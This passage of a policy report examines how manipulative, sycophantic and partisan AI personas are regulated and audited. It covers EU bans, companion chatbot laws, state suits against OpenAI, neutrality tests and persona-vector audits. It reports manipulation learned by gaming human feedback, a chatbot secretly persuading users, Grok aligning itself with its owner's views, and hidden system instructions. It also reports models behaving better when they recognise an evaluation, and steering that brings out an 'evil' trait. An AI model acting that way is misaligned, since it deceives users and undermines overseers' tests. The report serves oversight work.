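Open-source systems are not exempt, and manipulation can be illegal even if the maker didn't intend it. The guidelines mention that a model can learn manipulative techniques by gaming reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that produced InstructGPT. A company that rewarded its model for good user ratings and accidentally made it manipulative could therefore break the law. The legal risk is lower if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

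Most custom personas would not meet the fourth condition. For example, the guidelines allow a companion whose human-like manner keeps users more engaged, unless it also manipulates or deceives people in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A sarcastic chatbot is clearly legal, and a partisan one usually would be.

The chatbot that secretly argued against its users' views for eight weeks is a harder case. Its hidden aim might well meet the second condition, but it barely changed those views, and a changed opinion about a policy is hard to describe as significant harm. The ban doesn't depend on how many minds an assistant changes. The openly persuasive conversation in the same experiment was far more effective, but the guidelines would probably treat it as lawful persuasion, which they describe as open about its aims and based on accurate information. A developer who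 pushes a model to produce as many facts as possible may lose that defence, because accuracy tends to fall.

A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. One example is a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. Companion apps for teenagers are much closer to breaking this ban than they are to breaking the general one.

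National market surveillance authorities enforce both bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. An authority must show a plausible link between the technique and the decision, and between the decision and the harm. This is difficult when its only evidence is a complaint and a chatbot that answers differently each time.

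European consumer law sets a lower bar. A practice only has to be likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase, with no requirement of significant harm. The law could apply to a companion that flatters people into buying a subscription, but it wouldn't apply to a free chatbot that promotes a political party.

### What disclosure tells the user

Since 2 August 2026, providers in the EU have had to design chatbots so that users know they are talking to an AI, and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The marking duty applies from 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market before August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest has to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person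 reviews the text or takes editorial control. Mondaq (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

CopyCop's fake newspapers are a clear example of what the last duty is for. A duty to label its own articles is unlikely to affect the network, because it hides who runs it and its suspected operator lives in Moscow, though an honest local newspaper that uses the same models will comply.

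The notice also omits the custom persona's instructions, which a user would most want to know. People who asked Grok about politics on X in July 2025 already knew it was an AI, and a reminder would not have revealed the new line in its instructions. Knowing that a reply came from an AI also did little to reduce its influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

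California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers people in the state a chatbot that can meet their social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It sets no minimum size or amount of compute, so it can cover a hobbyist with a website as well as Character.AI. It exempts customer service bots, many game characters and simple voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it may be unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots.

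An operator must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also publish a plan for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI.

A user injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. One successful claim would cost an operator at least 20 times as much as a $49 training run. That may deter careless small operators more than a distant regulator, provided the user can find out who the operator is.

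The state itself will receive little information. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made and describe their procedures for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. An earlier draft, according to a California Assembly analysis, required regular independent audits and a public summary of the results, but the final law requires neither. A companion could tell every user that they are always right and still comply, as long as it handled suicide risk properly and made the required disclosures.

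New York's law is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires anyone offering an AI companion to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state attorney general enforces it (Mondaq's *State companion bot laws*).

Both states may still change their approach. California's governor signed more bills to protect children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). By contrast, a December 2025 federal executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York laws raise the bar in addressing AI safety*. The order can't cancel those laws by itself.

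None of this helps when there is no operator. When someone downloads a companion model and runs it on a laptop, no one is responsible for noticing if that person is in danger.

### The attorneys general's case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks.

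OpenAI responded that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls. The states still have to prove their claims.

The suits rest on consumer protection laws (AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026)). These laws apply however a company gave its product a persona, so a flattering system prompt could count as much as a training run. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal test results and messages that outsiders rarely see otherwise. In a dispute over flattery, relevant evidence would include doubts like those OpenAI's expert testers raised before the April 2025 update.

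The amounts at stake can be large. Eight states sued OpenAI after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a state has little reason to spend years suing a hobbyist with 50 users, and even a well-known company may run out of money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows.

Attorneys general also choose their targets. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, whereas 42 joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The partisan imbalance may not matter much here, because child safety has support in both parties. It would matter more if officials used the same laws against an assistant because they disliked its politics.

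### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*). A buyer is well placed to check this, because it can test an assistant before paying and stop paying if the assistant changes. The social network Gab, CopyCop and RightWingGPT's maker don't need federal contracts, so the rule gives them no reason to change anything.

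The version a government buys may also differ from the version everyone else uses. Overseers who tested the business version of Grok, for example, would have learned very little about the more slanted version on X.

A purchasing rule also needs a definition of neutrality. AI companies have tuned their models against their own neutrality tests, but Stray and colleagues point out that these tests are proprietary and their methods opaque, and propose a public test instead.

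### Neutrality as balanced approval

Their definition starts from an issue that divides people into two sides. Let s₁ and s₂ be each side's average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer drops out if another answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

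neutral answer = answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

A refusal may offend both sides equally, but it isn't neutral in this sense, because a better answer would please both sides more.

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry, and collected eight answers to each question. Five models each gave their ordinary answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that had a short paragraph for each side and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants rated one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it.

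| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
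| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's answers had almost no political lean on average, but they were never the neutral ones, and both liberals and conservatives liked the balanced answer more. Grok's lean also varied widely by topic. Liberals liked its answers more on abortion, and conservatives liked them more on deportation. An overseer who looked only at the average would have missed this.

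Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can still agree that an answer is good. Each side approved of the balanced answer about six points less than an answer that took its own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, at 26 points for conservatives on abortion and 14 for liberals on police funding. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought the issue had only one side.

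This test is useful to overseers because it needs only an assistant's answers, not its weights, so it also works on closed assistants. But it measures approval rather than accuracy, and it covers only answers to single questions, rated by Americans recruited online.

A test of neutrality has to show the same answers to both sides, as this study did. A sycophantic assistant could give conservatives the conservative answer and liberals the liberal one, and would then score about 0.75 with both, higher than the balanced answer. Anyone who only asked the assistant's own users whether they found it fair could easily mistake it for a neutral one.

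### An audit of 53 traits

Some unwanted behaviour doesn't show up in ordinary answers but is easy to bring out. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues looked for it with persona vectors. They made each vector by comparing a model's internal states when it does and doesn't express a trait. They then scored each trait from 0 to 100 in the ordinary model, and again after adding that trait's vector at full strength.

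| Class | Ordinary score | Gain from steering | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 | The model already expresses the trait |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 | The trait is present but mostly hidden |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable vector | The model resists the trait |

The audit covered two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The next table gives the number of natural, steerable and intractable traits, in that order.

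| Kind of trait | Total | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients, such as empathy | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and character, such as sarcasm | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teaching children, such as patience | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Doing tasks as an agent, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged ten of the 17 patient-related traits undesirable. All six natural traits were among the desirable ones, so an ordinary test of either model as released would have found a fairly good listener. But almost all the undesirable traits, including premature reassurance and getting too intimate with a patient, were steerable, so other people could make versions of the models that show them.

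The two models differed most in general character. Qwen was steerable on 16 of the 19 traits, while gpt-oss expressed or resisted most of them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training committed gpt-oss more firmly to a character. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only two models, which differ in size and maker.

The labels are also rough. Changing the required gain from 10 to 5 or 15 would relabel up to ten traits per model. There was only one psychologist, and gpt-oss judged all the answers, including its own. More importantly for partisan assistants, none of the 53 traits is about politics, so RightWingGPT could have passed this audit without anyone noticing that it was conservative.

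### Why a base model can't vouch for its variants

The audit shows how quickly a clean result can go out of date. The ordinary gpt-oss refused to write any examples of "evil", one of the 53 traits, so Zeng and colleagues couldn't make a vector for the trait and classed it as intractable. They then tried AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a variant that someone had trained to put completing a task above honesty and consent, and had published on Hugging Face. Given the same instructions, the variant wrote evil answers that scored 56 on average, while its ordinary answers scored 4.

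So an auditor who had correctly approved gpt-oss would have been wrong to extend that approval to the variant. Zeng and colleagues also added the variant's evil vector to the unmodified gpt-oss, which raised its average evil score to as high as 62. The scores varied widely, and the model sometimes identified in its reasoning that it was heading toward something harmful and changed course.

Every variant therefore needs its own test, which can take a lot of computing time. The full procedure took 9.6 hours per trait for Qwen on one GPU, or over 500 hours for all 53 traits. Zeng and colleagues also tried a shortcut without steering, in which they asked the model 20 to 40 questions per trait and guessed the class mostly from the ordinary score. This gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss, using about a thirtieth as many generated answers.

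If the time falls in proportion, the shortcut takes about 17 hours per model. Screening 50,000 variants a year would then take 850,000 GPU-hours, or about 97 GPUs running all year. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2.6 million a year. A public agency could pay for this, and it is much more realistic than asking 36 officials to read 50,000 files. It would be harder to find out which variants exist, which ones people use and with what system prompts.

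A model may also behave better when it is being tested. The European Commission's examples of deceptive behaviour include a system that recognises an evaluation, stops doing something undesirable and starts again afterwards.

### What a published prompt proves

After Grok's failures in July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions and posted the changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Willison (2025) reviewed them. xAI told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust web sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked".

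This is more than most companies reveal. Anyone can read the exact wording, discuss it and compare it with the previous version. But reading a prompt isn't enough. xAI said Grok had been searching for Musk's opinions because it reasoned that, as xAI's model, it should align itself with the company. If that is correct, the behaviour came from the model's reasoning, and the prompt contained no instruction to agree with Musk.

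The bigger problem is that Grok may not be running on the prompt xAI posts on GitHub. xAI could use a different one, or add instructions before a request reaches the model. The researchers who tested Grok before the 2026 midterms found additional hidden instructions in some requests.

If outsiders have API access to the same model without the company's own instructions, they can give it the published prompt, ask it and the public assistant the same political questions many times, and compare the answers. Suppose the model takes a right-wing position in 15 of 50 tries with the published prompt, and the public assistant does so in 30 of 50. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap, but the gap wouldn't prove that the company had lied, because the public assistant might use a newer model or different search results.

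A match does not rule out hidden instructions. The secret instruction in the eight-week persuasion experiment took effect only when a conversation offered a chance to use it. An overseer who asked a few hundred test questions on other subjects would have seen an ordinary assistant. To rule out hidden instructions, an independent inspector would have to check the company's servers repeatedly, because an employee can change a prompt in minutes.

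### Companies that stand between makers and users

Distributors can act faster than courts, and they don't need to prove that a law has been broken.

| Distributor | What it can see | What it can do | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app and its reviews, but usually not the prompt on the maker's server | Remove the app | Websites and programs that people install themselves |
| Model-hosting site | The weights and their description | Remove the model | People who already have a copy, and anyone who only writes a prompt |
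| Social platform | Posts, accounts and how they spread | Label, limit or remove them | Private chats elsewhere, and the platform's own assistant |
| Payment firm | The seller and the payments | Refuse to process them | Free personas and makers with other funding |

An app store would have considerable power over a companion service that depends on its app, as Character.AI largely does on teenagers' phones. A hosting site can make a variant like AMORAL-GPT-OSS harder to find. Neither could do much about CopyCop, which ran its own models, but social platforms could do more because it depended on influencers. Payment firms have the least influence, since a hobbyist may charge nothing for a persona and a covert network may have state funding.

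Distribution can't be a check on a maker that owns the distributor. X carried Grok's answers, and Musk controls both.

Distributors' power to remove personas also worries people who care about free expression. A distributor can remove a persona because it is harmful, unpopular, or a competitor to the distributor's own assistant, and the maker may never learn which. If a handful of app stores and payment firms all refused conservative or socialist assistants, they would restrict political speech as effectively as many laws do, without a judge or a right of appeal. Even well-meaning distributors will make mistakes if they have to judge thousands of cheap personas by their descriptions.

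Removing risky models also makes oversight harder. Zeng and colleagues could show how to bring out hidden behaviour in gpt-oss because somebody had published a bad variant of it. They withheld the evil vector itself but said they might share sensitive material with other researchers on request. A hosting site could similarly restrict access to its riskiest models instead of deleting them.

It seems reasonable for distributors to be strict about deception and lenient about opinions. They could require makers to say who runs a persona, what it is for and who pays for it, and remove makers who lie. This takes less political judgment than deciding which views are acceptable, and it would give a removed maker something specific to dispute. But checking even these facts costs money, and a distributor earns little from a persona with 50 users.

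### Labelled personas and hidden ones

Some people don't see partisan assistants as a problem. A socialist, a Catholic and a libertarian may each want an assistant that shares their starting point, much as they might subscribe to different magazines. Cheap tuning lets small groups have one without asking a large company for permission. Stray and colleagues agree there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy. They also note that a mediator with a known connection to one side of a conflict can sometimes be effective, and suggest that people might trust an openly partisan AI in the same way.

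On this view, a persona becomes a problem when it hides its purpose. Readers who know that a chatbot belongs to a political party can discount what it says, but readers of a fake local newspaper can't because they don't know its purpose. The European distinction between persuasion and manipulation follows similar reasoning, and it explains why a clearly labeled $49 party chatbot deserves less attention than a secret edit to an assistant with millions of users.

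The eight-week experiment is a partial objection because hidden persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion, but the experiment tested only one restrained instruction. Deceiving users would still be wrong even if it changed no votes.

Stray and colleagues have a different worry about plural assistants: they would rather have some AI sources that nearly everyone trusts than many conflicting ones, each trusted by one camp. Labels may be enough if people use a partisan assistant for some questions and a general one for others. But if people ask only the assistant that agrees with them, an honest label won't stop the two camps from drifting apart. The small loss of approval for balanced answers suggests that general assistants can keep most partisan users, at least on issues less heated than abortion.

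Labels are least useful against flattery. Somebody who picks a companion called "Always On Your Side" knows it will take their side and may want it for that reason. Because the flattery is disclosed, a rule against deception doesn't cover it, and the harm may only show up months later in how the user treats other people.
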